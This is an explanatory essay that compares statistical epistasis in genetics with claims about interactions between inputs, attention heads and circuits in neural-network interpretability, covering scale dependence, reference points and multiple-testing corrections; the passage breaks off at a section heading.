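# False discoveries of interactions in neural network interpretability, and what gene epistasis studies teach about them

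## What an interaction is in genetics and in neural networks

Epistasis is the geneticists' name for interaction between genetic variants. Two variants interact when their joint effect on a trait differs from the sum of their separate effects. Biologists have used the word since 1909, but Ignatieva and Ferreira (2025) point out in *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies* that searches of human data have found few cases. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, now make the same kind of claim about two words in a sentence or two components inside a network. Both fields compute the same quantity, and geneticists have had longer to find out how such claims go wrong.

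### Four measurements

Suppose two variants, A and B, affect a plant's height, and a grower measures four plants in centimetres (the numbers are invented).

| | without B | with B |
|---|---|---|
| **without A** | 10 | 13 |
| **with A** | 12 | 20 |

Variant A alone adds 2 cm and variant B alone adds 3 cm. These are the main effects. An additive model, in which the outcome is a sum of separate effects and nothing else, predicts 15 cm for the plant with both variants. That plant stands at 20 cm, and the interaction is the 5 cm left over. With f for the outcome:

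f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither) = 20 − 12 − 13 + 10 = 5

The 5 cm is also the amount by which B changes the effect of A, since variant A adds 2 cm in a plant without B and 7 cm in a plant with it. Whether two variants interact can depend on the scale of measurement, so a pair that interacts in centimetres may not interact in log-centimetres.

Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2016), in *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*, write the contrast for two mutations as (y₁₁ − y₁₀) − (y₀₁ − y₀₀), which is the calculation from the plant example with the terms regrouped. In protein biochemistry, the four values are typically free energies measured for the unmutated protein, each single mutant and the double mutant. When two proteins bind at equilibrium, there is a physical reason to expect the effects of independent mutations on free energy to add up. Most traits have no such justification, and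 Poelwijk and colleagues insist that researchers first state what independence would look like.

The same table applies to two words in a sentence. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) define the same four-term expression for input features and note that it equals zero when two features do not interact. Here the features are the words of a film review, and the outcome is the score that a sentiment classifier assigns to the review. To remove a word, they replace its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network, with zeros. In the sentence "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the negation produced an interaction equal to 0.778 of the total change in score. Redundant words also interact. In *Explaining Explanations* (2020), a classifier rates "a bad movie" as negative with confidence 0.9981 and "a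 bad, terrible movie" with confidence 0.9983. Adding "terrible" barely changes the confidence, partly because confidence cannot exceed 1.

Inside a network, A and B can be attention heads, the components of a transformer language model that carry information from one word position to another. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 of them. The task was to finish sentences like "When Ann and Bob met, Bob gave the book to" with the right name. The outcome was the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and the wrong name. One head, L10H7, favours the wrong name, so that removing it improves the logit difference by 1.25. If head L8H6 is already gone, removing L10H7 improves it by only 0.62. The contrast is therefore −0.63 on the logit difference.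 (Vaidvanathan and colleagues count falls in the output as positive, which reverses the sign.)

Some interpretability researchers have borrowed both the term "epistasis" and its formula from genetics. In *Structure is not mechanism*, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) compute what they call pairwise epistasis between two rows of weights in DNABERT-2, a network trained on DNA sequences. Deleting one row raised the network's loss, its measure of error, by 0.0218, and deleting the other raised it by 0.0064. Deleting both raised it by 2.0400, which is 2.0118 more than the sum of the separate increases, and this excess is the interaction. It is an interaction between parts of the network, not between genes.

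### The rest of the genome, the rest of the sentence

The plant example had only two variants, but a genome has millions and a review has hundreds of words, and the contrast for one pair can change depending on the other variants or words. Biochemists usually measure the contrast against one fixed background, the unmutated protein. The alternative is to average it over many backgrounds, which Poelwijk and colleagues explain is close to what population geneticists do. They show that both versions, and regression too, are forms of one operation, the Walsh-Hadamard transform. Interpretability researchers also use this operation, but call it a Fourier transform. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) mask random subsets of an input, record a language model's output each time, and estimate Fourier coefficients that they treat as interactions. If the input has only two words, the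 coefficient for the pair is the same contrast as in the plant example, divided by four.

Whether a pair interacts can depend on how one averages over backgrounds. Take a vote of three, in which the outcome is 1 if at least two members vote yes and 0 otherwise. For members 1 and 2, the contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 when member 3 votes no, and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when member 3 votes yes. An older measure, the Shapley interaction index, weights the two cases equally and gives zero for every pair. The index of Dhamdhere and colleagues gives more weight to the case in which member 3 votes no, and the result is one third. Both calculations are correct and free of noise, and they differ only in the weighting. A report that "these two interact" is therefore incomplete unless it names the background, or the average over backgrounds, that produced the number.

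### Masking, additivity and mechanism

William Bateson introduced the word "epistatic" to describe masking, in which a variant at one place in the genome prevents a variant at another from showing its effect. This is more specific than defining an interaction as whatever remains after adding the separate effects. Cordell (2002), in *Epistasis*, illustrates masking with hair colour in mice. A mouse with neither variant is white, variant B turns it black, and variant G turns it grey. A mouse with both is grey, so G masks the effect of B and not the reverse.

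Ronald Fisher's 1918 usage is statistical and means a departure from additivity in the effects of variants on a measured trait. The reviewer of Fisher's paper already noticed that the two definitions differ. If white is scored as 0, grey as 1 and black as 2, the mouse example gives a contrast of 1 − 2 − 1 + 0 = −2. This shows that the effects are not additive, but one has to look at the four cells to see which gene masks which.

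In Cordell's other example, a predisposing genotype at either of two places in the genome is enough to cause a disease. Geneticists have traditionally counted this as an absence of epistasis, because the two causes seem to work through separate pathways. But if a person already has one of the genotypes, the other has no visible effect, so by Bateson's definition it is masked. The probabilities of disease, which are 0 with neither genotype and 1 with either or both, also don't fit an additive model.

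Later writers have tried to clarify the vocabulary. Functional epistasis is a mechanism, such as two proteins acting on each other in a cell, while statistical epistasis is a departure from an additive model in a population. *A Developmental Systems Perspective on Epistasis* describes another term, compositional epistasis, which the geneticist Phillips proposed for the classical usage. *How to increase our belief in discovered statistical interactions* notes that compositional epistasis is not equivalent to an interaction term in a statistical model.

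Cordell objects to testing for statistical interaction and then reporting functional interaction, because many mechanisms can produce the same pattern of data. She cites epidemiological work in which five very different causal mechanisms all lead to the same multiplicative model of two risk factors. Researchers are likely to learn much about mechanism from the test only if they can describe a biological model in some detail beforehand. *Prediction and Interaction in Complex Disease Genetics* discusses an overinterpreted result, a much-cited report that life stress and a variant of the gene *5-HTT* interact in depression. The published tests concerned only quantitative interaction, a difference in the size of an effect. The figures suggested a difference in kind, but they plotted fitted values from regression equations rather than observed data.

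Variants can also interact biologically and leave hardly any statistical interaction, because an additive model gives each variant its average effect across the people in the sample, and that average absorbs part of the joint effect. The essay *Beneath the surface of the sum* simulates a trait that depends on the product of two variants and fits an additive model to it. With the same underlying biology, the additive model captures 80% of the epistatic effect when each variant has a frequency of 50%, but only 17% when each has a frequency of 5%.

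Experimenters can delete parts of a neural network directly, but this does not settle the mechanism behind an interaction. In SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model, Tzanakakis and colleagues found a row of weights whose deletion raised the loss by 287.2%, and another in the same layer whose deletion raised it by 2.2%. Deleting both raised it by only 2.1%, so deleting the second row prevented nearly all the damage from deleting the first. This resembles Bateson's masking, although Tzanakakis and colleagues do not use the term. They got the same values when they repeated the measurements with independent code. They also found that the rows were aligned, whereas opposite directions would have suggested simple cancellation. The interaction is well established, but they propose no mechanism for it and none is known.

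### How geneticists and interpretability researchers collect their data

Most human evidence comes from genome-wide association studies. Researchers record which letters many thousands of people carry at a large number of single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), positions in the genome where people commonly differ by one letter. They then test the SNPs one at a time for association with a trait. A SNP that passes the test may not affect the trait itself. Nearby stretches of DNA tend to be inherited together, so their variants are correlated in the population. This correlation, called linkage disequilibrium, lets a measured SNP stand in for an unmeasured one, which geneticists call tagging. Tagging makes the studies affordable, but it also means that Cordell's warning applies, and a true interaction will probably look weaker between two tagging SNPs than between the variants that affect the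 trait.

To look for epistasis, the analyst adds a product to the regression:

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂ + ε

Here y is the trait, ε is noise, and x₁ and x₂ indicate whether a person carries each variant. If each x is 0 or 1, then β₁₂ is the contrast from the plant table, estimated from groups of people instead of single plants. The analyst cannot choose how many people are in each group. If two independent variants each have a frequency of 5%, only 0.25% of chromosome sets carry both.

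Interpretability researchers can fill all four cells at will on the same input. The simplest way is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, an average or its value from another input. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) loosely compares removing an attention head to a genetic knockout, in which biologists disable a gene to see what goes wrong.

Activation patching is a more targeted method. The researcher runs the network on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one that lacks the relevant information, then reruns it on one of the prompts with one component's activation (its internal output) taken from the run on the other. "Noising" puts a corrupted activation into the clean run, and "denoising" puts a clean activation into the corrupted run. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the two effects differ by an interaction, and the plant table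 shows why. Let A stand for "this head gets its clean activation" and B for "the rest of the network gets the clean prompt". Denoising measures f(A) − f(neither), noising measures f(AB) − f(B), and subtracting the first from the second gives the four-term contrast. For head L9H9 of GPT-2 small, denoising gives 2.575 and noising gives 0.294, so the interaction is −2.281. The result of patching one head at a time can therefore include an interaction, even in a study that never mentions interactions.

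Heads and weight rows are parts of the architecture and need not match any idea a person would recognise. To find better units, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the first network's activations. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned features from a large dictionary. A learned feature is a direction in the first network's activations that researchers take to represent a concept. Crosscoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders, learn such features across several layers or models. Papers on input attribution use "feature" differently, to mean a word or an image patch.

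A circuit, by contrast, is a small set of a network's components and connections that can achieve nearly all, or at least a good part, of the whole network's performance on a given task. This is how *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word. The full graph has attention heads and MLP blocks (the other main component of a transformer) as its nodes, and an edge wherever one component reads another's output. Researchers traced the first circuits by hand. Automated methods such as ACDC now use patching to measure how much each edge affects the network's output, and discard the edges with the smallest effects. Researchers then score the remaining circuit for faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour on its own.

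### Three kinds of claim

Claims about *interactions between inputs* concern which combinations of words or image patches change an output. Butler and colleagues regard such claims as a precursor to asking how the network computes with those inputs. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports that an input usually yields 50 to 150 interactions, and treats these as a language model's "primitive inference patterns". This interpretation uses "interaction" in the functional sense rather than the statistical one, so it needs more support than a good fit to the model's outputs.

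*Interactions between internal features or components* are interactions between parts of the network itself. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studies them in GPT-2 small, which has heads that copy the right name in the name-completion task and backup heads that can take over from them. Ablating eleven of these heads one at a time reduced the model's performance by a total of 0.67, while ablating them together reduced it by 1.30. In a control, the effects of ablating a random set of the same size were approximately additive. The evidence for learned features is more exploratory. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) ranks pairs of features by an interaction score and sorts 1,536 features into 73 clusters. The hope is that this could eventually show which features belong together in circuits.

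A *circuit* is a selected subgraph of the network, and its components need not interact. Suppose a hundred heads each add a fixed amount to the output, with five adding a large amount and the rest almost nothing. A circuit search would return those five, and the circuit would be highly faithful, but the interaction between every pair of heads would be exactly zero. Two heads can also interact strongly without forming a circuit, because they may need a dozen others to do the task.

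Interactions between heads affect a circuit's faithfulness score, which is measured by ablating the heads outside the circuit. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the published name-completion circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is working but push the output towards the wrong name when it is ablated, so the effect of ablating them depends on the state of the circuit.

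Circuit discovery therefore shares only some of the problems of epistasis research. In both fields, researchers search an enormous number of candidates, keep the ones that did well, and may find that several do equally well. But a circuit has no product term, so the error of mistaking an overlooked additive cause for a product has no direct counterpart in circuit discovery.

### Three ways to be false

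A reported interaction may reflect no real effect. In genetics, this usually happens because of chance and the large number of tests. In a deterministic network with one fixed input, however, the four-cell contrast has no sampling error, so repeating the measurement should give the same number. Chance comes in when a researcher generalises from the tested prompts to a behaviour, or estimates the interactions from a sample of masks instead of measuring every cell. How often published interpretability claims are false for this reason is an empirical question that cannot be settled by analogy with genetics.

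The second possibility is that *the effect exists but is additive*. The pair correlates with something that does influence the outcome, but its two members don't interact. Ignatieva and Ferreira describe the standard genetic case, called phantom epistasis, in which an unmeasured variant with a purely additive effect happens to correlate with the joint presence of two measured SNPs. A 2014 study of gene expression, since retracted, reported interactions that later work explained in this way. Ordinary tagging is a milder problem because a SNP that merely tags a cause is still evidence of an additive effect nearby, whereas a phantom interaction gets the kind of effect wrong. For networks, this possibility has so far only been inferred from the algebra of regression, and it threatens studies that fit a model to observed activations more than studies that set all four cells by hand. It applies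 to a claim about a circuit only if the claim includes the parts working jointly.

Finally, *the effect may be real while other explanations fit equally well*. Cordell's five mechanisms behind one risk pattern are the genetic example, and in this case the parallel in networks has been demonstrated. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models for a single task, copying a token (a word or piece of a word) from earlier in a sequence. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, which many researchers would have taken as evidence of different mechanisms. Yet edges specific to one frequency band also worked for the others, and in every model but the smallest, a core shared across most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this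 mismatch "phantom specialization". The circuits did perform the copying, but it would have been wrong to conclude from their different edges that the model copies rare and common tokens differently.

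## Why an interaction can appear on one scale and vanish on another

An interaction is the difference between a combined effect and the sum of the separate effects, so its size depends on the scale used to measure them. The same network output can be expressed as a probability, a log probability or a logit (the network's raw score), but effects that add up on one of these scales will usually not add up on the others. This discrepancy would remain even with unlimited, noise-free data.

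### One output on three scales

Suppose a classifier decides whether a film review is positive. Its logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability it gives to "positive". The logit is −3 when the review contains neither of two particular words, and each word adds 2 whether or not the other is present.

| | logit | probability | log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **neither word** | −3 | 0.047 | −3.049 |
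| **word A only** | −1 | 0.269 | −1.313 |
| **word B only** | −1 | 0.269 | −1.313 |
| **both words** | 1 | 0.731 | −0.313 |
| **interaction** | 0 | +0.241 | −0.735 |

The last row is the four-term contrast from the plant example. In logits it is zero by construction. In probability the words seem to reinforce each other, because B adds 0.222 without A and 0.462 with it. In log-probability they seem partly redundant, because B multiplies the probability by 5.7 without A and by only 2.7 with it. Two researchers could do correct arithmetic on the same four outputs, and one could report synergy while the other reports redundancy.

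The curve that turns logits into probabilities is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The step from −3 to −1 lies mostly on the flat part, while the step from −1 to 1 crosses the steepest part. If the review starts at −1 instead of −3, the four logits are −1, 1, 1 and 3, and the interaction in probability becomes −0.24. If it starts at −2, the interaction is exactly zero. The other words in the review set the starting point, so they can reverse the sign of the interaction in probability even though A and B still add the same amounts to the logit. In log-probability, the interaction is negative from any starting point, because the log-probability curve keeps getting flatter as the logit rises.

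The formal definition of an interaction used in machine learning also depends on the scale of the output. In *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) count two features as interacting if the model's output cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one of the two features. By this definition, x and y interact in a model that outputs xy but not in one that outputs log(xy), because log(xy) = log x + log y.

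### Interactions that no rescaling removes

Some interactions survive every strictly increasing change of scale, meaning any change that preserves the order of values, but others disappear. If a model outputs 1 when neither of two features is present, 2 with only the first, 3 with only the second, and 6 with both, the interaction is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. Taking logarithms removes it, because log 6 = log 2 + log 3 and log 1 = 0.

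| removable | without B | with B |
|---|---|---|
| **without A** | 1 | 3 |
| **with A** | 2 | 6 |

Swapping the two values on the right gives a table that no increasing change of scale can make additive.

| not removable | without B | with B |
|---|---|---|
| **without A** | 1 | 6 |
| **with A** | 2 | 3 |

Here A raises the outcome from 1 to 2 when B is absent and lowers it from 6 to 3 when B is present. No increasing scale can remove this interaction, because it would keep the first effect positive and the second negative, while additivity requires A to have the same effect in both columns. In a table of four cells, apart from one borderline case, some increasing scale removes the interaction if and only if neither factor's effect reverses direction.

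In the borderline case, a factor has an effect in one column and exactly none in the other, as when either of two genotypes is enough to cause a disease. Changing to another increasing scale can't remove this interaction, because an effect of zero stays zero. But an instrument that gives the same reading for everything above some limit could produce such a table from causes whose effects add, and the original values couldn't be recovered from its readings.

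The rule separates two of the network results described earlier. In SmolLM2-1.7B, deleting one row of weights raised the loss in the intact network but lowered it once another row was gone. No rescaling of the loss can remove this reversal. In DNABERT-2, each deletion raised the loss whether or not the other row was there, so a scale exists on which those rows do not interact. That scale would have to compress a joint increase that was about 70 times the sum of the two separate increases, and there is no independent reason to measure loss that way. Calling a single interaction "removable" is therefore a weak objection, but it is stronger when the same rescaling removes many interactions.

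With more than two factors, there are more ways for an interaction to remain on every increasing scale. Suppose mutation M gives an outcome of 3 and mutation N gives 4, but in a protein that already carries mutation I, adding M gives 9 and adding N gives 7. Each mutation always raises the outcome, but I reverses the order of M and N, and no increasing scale can undo that reversal. Carlson, Andrews and Simons (2025), in *Distinguishing direct interactions from global epistasis using rank statistics*, use this idea to test for interactions. They rank the mutants within each genetic background and look for pairs whose ranks shift by more than measurement noise would explain. In three experiments on proteins, the test found known points of physical contact about as accurately as more complicated methods did.

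The rank test is unreliable where the curve is flat, as it is among mutants that barely function, because the differences there are smaller than the noise and the ranks are close to random. The test also assumes that all the mutations act on a single underlying quantity. If they act on two, the rank order can change without any direct interaction.

### Additive and multiplicative risks

Geneticists faced the problem of scale when they modelled disease risk. Cordell lists five models of how two risks combine, each additive on some scale. If 4.7% of people with neither risk genotype fall ill, and 26.9% of people with either one alone (the numbers from the film review), each model predicts a different risk for people with both.

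| model | what adds up | predicted joint risk |
|---|---|---|
| **additive** | probability of disease | 0.490 |
| **heterogeneity** | logarithm of the probability of staying healthy | 0.439 |
| **multiplicative** | logarithm of the probability of disease | 1.525 |
| **probit** | an unobserved liability that causes disease above a threshold | 0.669 |
| **log-odds** | logit | 0.731 |

The multiplicative prediction exceeds 100%, so it cannot be a probability. If 73.1% of the people with both genotypes fall ill, an analyst working in log-odds reports no interaction, while one working in probabilities reports an excess of 24 percentage points. Cordell found that some researchers had used "epistasis" for a departure from additive risk and others for a departure from multiplicative risk, often without specifying which. Many chose a scale for convenience, since standard software for logistic regression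 tests for interaction in log-odds, whereas in 2002 testing against additive risk required specialist software or writing one's own program.

### One curve for many mutations

According to Carlson and colleagues, Ronald Fisher used the term "metrical bias" for apparent epistasis that comes from the choice of measurement, and he thought a suitable transformation could often remove it. Protein researchers now speak of *global epistasis*, in which each mutation adds a fixed amount to a hidden quantity, such as the energy that holds the protein in its folded shape, and a single curve converts that quantity into the measured one. *Specific epistasis* is what remains after accounting for the curve, and it arises from particular combinations of mutations.

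In *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, Sailer and Harms (2017) simulated five mutations with purely additive effects, passed the totals through a gently saturating curve, and fitted a model that assumed no curve. They found interactions among as many as four mutations, although the simulation contained none. To correct for this, they first plot each genotype's measured outcome against the sum of its mutations' average effects. A problem of scale makes the points as a whole follow a curve, while specific interactions move individual points away from it. They fit the curve, use it to straighten the measurements, and then calculate the interactions. In a simulation with both a curve and real interactions, the R² between the true and recovered interactions was 0.928 with this correction and 0.242 without it.

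Sailer and Harms then reanalysed seven published experiments and found curvature in five. The clearest changes were in a study of β-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria from antibiotics. Two large pairwise interactions, which the original researchers had singled out as shaping the enzyme's evolution, fell to almost zero, and 6 of the 27 interaction terms changed sign. The curve probably arose because the original researchers had ranked the variants by resistance and assigned them fitness values drawn from an exponential distribution. Sailer and Harms had half expected interactions among three or more mutations to disappear as well, but these remained in all seven experiments and accounted for between 2.2% and 31.0% of the variation.

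Later results have been mixed in the same way. Otwinowski, McCandlish and Plotkin (2018), in *Inferring the shape of global epistasis*, fitted a flexible increasing curve to data on three proteins. For some, additive effects and the curve accounted for nearly all the variation, while for others substantial specific epistasis remained. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, reported the largest reductions in epistasis. They reanalysed 20 datasets with an S-shaped curve that has only two adjustable numbers, a floor and a ceiling. In the median dataset, main effects explained 59% of the variation without the curve and 92% with it. The most extreme dataset covers 65,536 variants of an antibody against influenza B, of which 99.9% lie at the floor of the measurement. The curve raised the share of variation explained by main effects in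 that dataset from 1% to 97%.

### When the curve hides real interactions

Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), whose group produced several of those datasets, replied to an early version of the reanalysis in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*. They simulated twelve mutations with four specific pairwise interactions and no global curve. When they fitted main effects alone, the plot still curved. An analyst might naturally have blamed the instrument's limits and transformed the data to remove the curve, which would have hidden the four interactions. They also object to transforming measurements of binding energy, because independent effects on energy should already add up.

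Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *On the Analysis of Protein Genetic Architecture*, answer that none of these experiments measures energy directly. Researchers infer it from a signal such as fluorescence, and every such assay can register only a limited range of signal. Near the limits of that range, the inferred energies are distorted too. They found that the curve improved the fit in 17 of the 20 datasets, and that it helped most where many variants had signals at a limit. In their simulations, fitting the curve and the specific interactions together did not hide real interactions.

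The two groups disagree most about the influenza B antibody, for which many variants show no detectable binding. To Dupic and colleagues, this suggests that several mutations have no effect separately but make binding possible together, which would be a strong interaction among many mutations. Park and colleagues interpret many of these variants as harmful ones whose differences the assay cannot detect. The data fit both explanations because a reading of zero doesn't show how far below the detection threshold a variant lies, so deciding between them would require a more sensitive assay.

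A good fit does not always show whether mutations interact. *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability* describes a set of antibody variants that two models fit well, one with specific interactions among pairs and triples of mutations and the other with a single global curve. Two of the mutations needed for the fittest variant had strong effects of their own in the first model and small ones in the second. The curve might also result from interactions. In *Global epistasis on fitness landscapes*, Diaz-Colunga, Skwara and colleagues (2023) describe how a global pattern could come from a nonlinearity inherent in the system or from many small interactions between mutations. A curve that fits well is therefore evidence that a few numbers can summarise many interactions, but it does not show whether the mutations act independently underneath.

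### The patching metric is a scale

Researchers who patch activations in a language model also have to choose how to measure its output. They usually use the logit difference, the probability of the right answer or the KL divergence, which measures how much the altered distribution over possible outputs differs from the original. The argument below follows from the formulas for these measures, not from results on any trained network.

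Suppose two attention heads each add 2 to the logit difference between the right and the wrong name, starting from −3, and no other names are possible. The numbers in the film-review table then apply unchanged. Denoising one head in the corrupted run raises the probability of the right name by 0.222, while noising it in the clean run lowers the probability by 0.462. A researcher comparing probabilities would rate the head about twice as important when using noising as when using denoising, although the head changes the logit difference by 2 in both cases.

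Measuring probability can also hide a head's effect almost completely. If the logit difference is −6, a head that subtracts another 2 lowers the probability of the right name from 0.0025 to 0.0003, a change too small to notice on a chart of probabilities.

KL divergence has a different problem, because it grows when the output moves away from the original in either direction. In a hypothetical network with a logit difference of 1, where head C contributes +2 and head D contributes −2, ablating C to zero gives a KL divergence of 0.46, and ablating D gives 0.27. Ablating both restores the original logit difference, so the divergence is 0 and the interaction is −0.74. The two heads add in logits, but ablating C raises the divergence when D is present and lowers it when D is ablated. Such a reversal would normally mean that no rescaling can remove the interaction. That rule doesn't apply here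 because KL divergence is not an increasing function of the logit difference. Reversals identify interactions that survive rescaling only in a measure that preserves the order of outputs, such as the logit difference.

### Softmax and normalisation

A language model chooses among thousands of tokens rather than two, which adds another source of apparent interaction. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so raising any token's logit lowers the probability of all the others. In a simple example, three candidate words start with equal logits. Component A adds 2 to the first word's logit, and component B adds 2 to the second's. The components act independently, but for the first word they interact by −0.09 in probability and by +0.62 in log-probability, because the words' probabilities share a denominator.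 The difference between the logits of the first and third words shows no interaction, because B changes neither.

Using logit differences removes the softmax but leaves the normalisation layers. A transformer's components add their outputs to a running total, a long list of numbers, and the network divides this total by a measure of its overall size before computing the final logits. Suppose the total has a size of 4 and nothing in it favours the right answer. Component A adds 3 in the direction of the right answer, which makes the size 5 by Pythagoras' theorem, so the normalised signal is 3/5, or 0.60. Component B adds 12 in a direction at right angles to both. With both components, the size is 13 and the signal is 3/13, or 0.23. B adds nothing in the direction of the right answer, so it has no effect on the signal without A, but it reduces A's effect by more than half.

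The network itself performs the division, so this interaction is not an artefact of the researcher's metric. But it is not specific to B, because any component with a large enough output would weaken A in the same way, just as a saturating assay shrinks the effect of every mutation near its ceiling. A claim that B specifically regulates A would need a control that replaces B with an unrelated component whose output is equally large. Researchers have to measure how large these effects are in a given network.

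### The choice of reference point

A scale needs a reference point as well as a unit. Dupic et al. and Park et al. both use the example of a protein that works only when it carries two mutations, so the four outcomes are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Measured from the unmutated protein, each mutation alone has no effect and the interaction is 1. Measured from the double mutant, undoing either mutation or both lowers the outcome by 1, which gives two main effects of −1 and an interaction of 1. Measured from the average of all four proteins, the two main effects and the interaction each have a coefficient of one quarter.

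Both groups agree that these descriptions cover the same four outcomes and can be converted into one another, but they disagree about which is more useful. Park and colleagues prefer the average because, across all possible variants, it leaves the least variation to be explained by interactions. Dupic and colleagues reply that an antibody evolves from a particular starting sequence, so the effects measured from that sequence are the ones that matter to its evolution. Both arguments are sound because they answer different questions.

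For networks, the corresponding choice is what to put in place of an ablated component. Let the output be the product xy of two components' activations, with x = y = 2 on the prompt under study. If the replacement values are x₀ and y₀, the interaction is

xy − x₀y − xy₀ + x₀y₀ = (x − x₀)(y − y₀).

For the same network and prompt, replacing both activations with zero gives an interaction of 4. If each component's average activation is 1, replacing them with their averages gives 1. Taking the replacements from another prompt, on which x is 3 and y is 1, gives −1. Protein researchers can use an unmutated protein that exists in nature as their reference, but a head may never output exactly zero or its average when the network runs normally. Activations from another prompt do occur, but they make the measured interaction depend on that prompt. Two papers that ablate the same pair of heads in different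 ways can therefore disagree about the sign of an interaction without either being wrong.

### Are logits a privileged scale?

Some scales have a claim to be the right one, so interactions may not be only a matter of convention. The oldest such claim concerns decisions. Suppose a treatment cancels the risk from genotype B in the disease example. Treating 1,000 people with both genotypes prevents 462 cases, while treating 1,000 people with only B prevents 222. A health service with few doses should treat the people with both, even though the log-odds add up perfectly. Differences in probability also matter to anyone who needs to know how often a model will give a wrong answer.

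The other claim is that the network's own computation is additive in logits. Every component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and apart from normalisation each logit is a weighted sum of the entries in that total. If two attention heads work independently and write directly to the output, their contributions to the logit difference should add, much as the effects of independent mutations on binding energy should add. Zero interaction is therefore a meaningful null hypothesis for logits, but not for probabilities.

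But the argument covers only what a head writes directly to the output. Later layers also read and transform what heads write, and those steps are not additive. Noising and denoising head L9H9 of GPT-2 small changed the logit difference by different amounts, which would not happen if heads added in logits. The argument is even weaker for words in a sentence, because a word's influence passes through every layer before it reaches a logit.

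One could equally argue that training made log-probability the important scale, because language models learn by minimising the average negative log-probability of the correct next token. On that scale, the two words in the film review interact by −0.74. The logit difference still seems the best default for claims about components, since an interaction found there cannot come from the softmax. Evidence is stronger when an effect on the logit difference reverses direction, because no change of scale that preserves the order of the outputs can remove the reversal. The heads outside GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit show such a reversal, supporting the right name while the circuit is working and the wrong one once it is gone.

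## How many pairs there are to test, and how much data each test needs

Once researchers have agreed on a scale, they still have to find the interacting pairs among millions or billions of candidates and distinguish each one from noise. The amount of data each test needs is a bigger obstacle than the number of tests.

### Counting the pairs

Any n items form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A genetic study that measures 528,509 SNPs, an ordinary number, has about 1.4 × 10¹¹ pairs to test. Computers can test this many. *Evaluation of epistasis detection methods for quantitative phenotypes* (Listopad, Renjith and Peng, 2026) estimates that PLINK, a standard program in genetics, would need 129 hours on 16 processors to test all pairs of a million SNPs in 10,000 people. Testing all triples is much less feasible, because 528,509 SNPs form 2.5 × 10¹⁶ of them.

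The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form only 10,296 pairs, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 edges in a standard version of the network's graph. In this version, each head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values, the three kinds of vector it uses to decide where to attend and what to copy. Nearly all of the edges run into attention heads, because each of these inputs can read from every component in the earlier layers.

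| | tests | expected below P = 0.05 by chance | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **single SNPs** | 528,509 | 26,425 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| **pairs of SNPs** | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 7 billion | 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| **single edges** | 32,491 | 1,625 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| **pairs of edges** | 5.3 × 10⁸ | 26 million | 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

A P value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect. Testing every edge pair at P < 0.05 would produce about 26 million false positives even if none of the pairs interacted.

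Circuit-discovery methods usually score edges one at a time, so the number of single edges is the more relevant count for them. But they then select a subgraph, and 32,491 edges give 2³²⁴⁹¹ possible subgraphs, a number with 9,781 digits. With so many candidates, several quite different subgraphs could do well on a small set of prompts by luck.

### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the probability of any false positive in the whole search at 5% or less. In *Exhaustive Genome-Wide Search for SNP-SNP Interactions Across 10 Human Diseases*, Murk and DeWan (2016) tested all pairs of about 300,000 SNPs and required P < 10⁻¹², close to what the correction prescribes. The correction is stricter than necessary when tests overlap, as they do in genetics, where neighbouring SNPs are correlated and many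 pairs are nearly the same test. Listopad and colleagues also used a threshold ten times looser for "suggestive" results. Tests of edges that feed the same attention head probably overlap too, although this is an inference from the genetic case.

A researcher who can tolerate some false positives can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. In the usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the researcher sorts all m P values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth value is no greater than 0.05 × k/m, and reports the first k results. If 10,000 edge pairs in GPT-2 small passed, the cutoff would be about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, ten thousand times looser than Bonferroni, and up to about 500 of the 10,000 would probably be false. The calculation is only valid if m includes every test, even those whose results the researcher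 threw away. Some newer methods control the same rate by adding decoy features, called knockoffs.

The choice of correction can greatly change a list of findings. *EpiSNPdb*, a database of genetic interactions in cancer, contains 202,032 candidate pairs from three kinds of test. Only 28,817 pass the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and the database keeps the rest as exploratory candidates.

### Why an interaction needs more data

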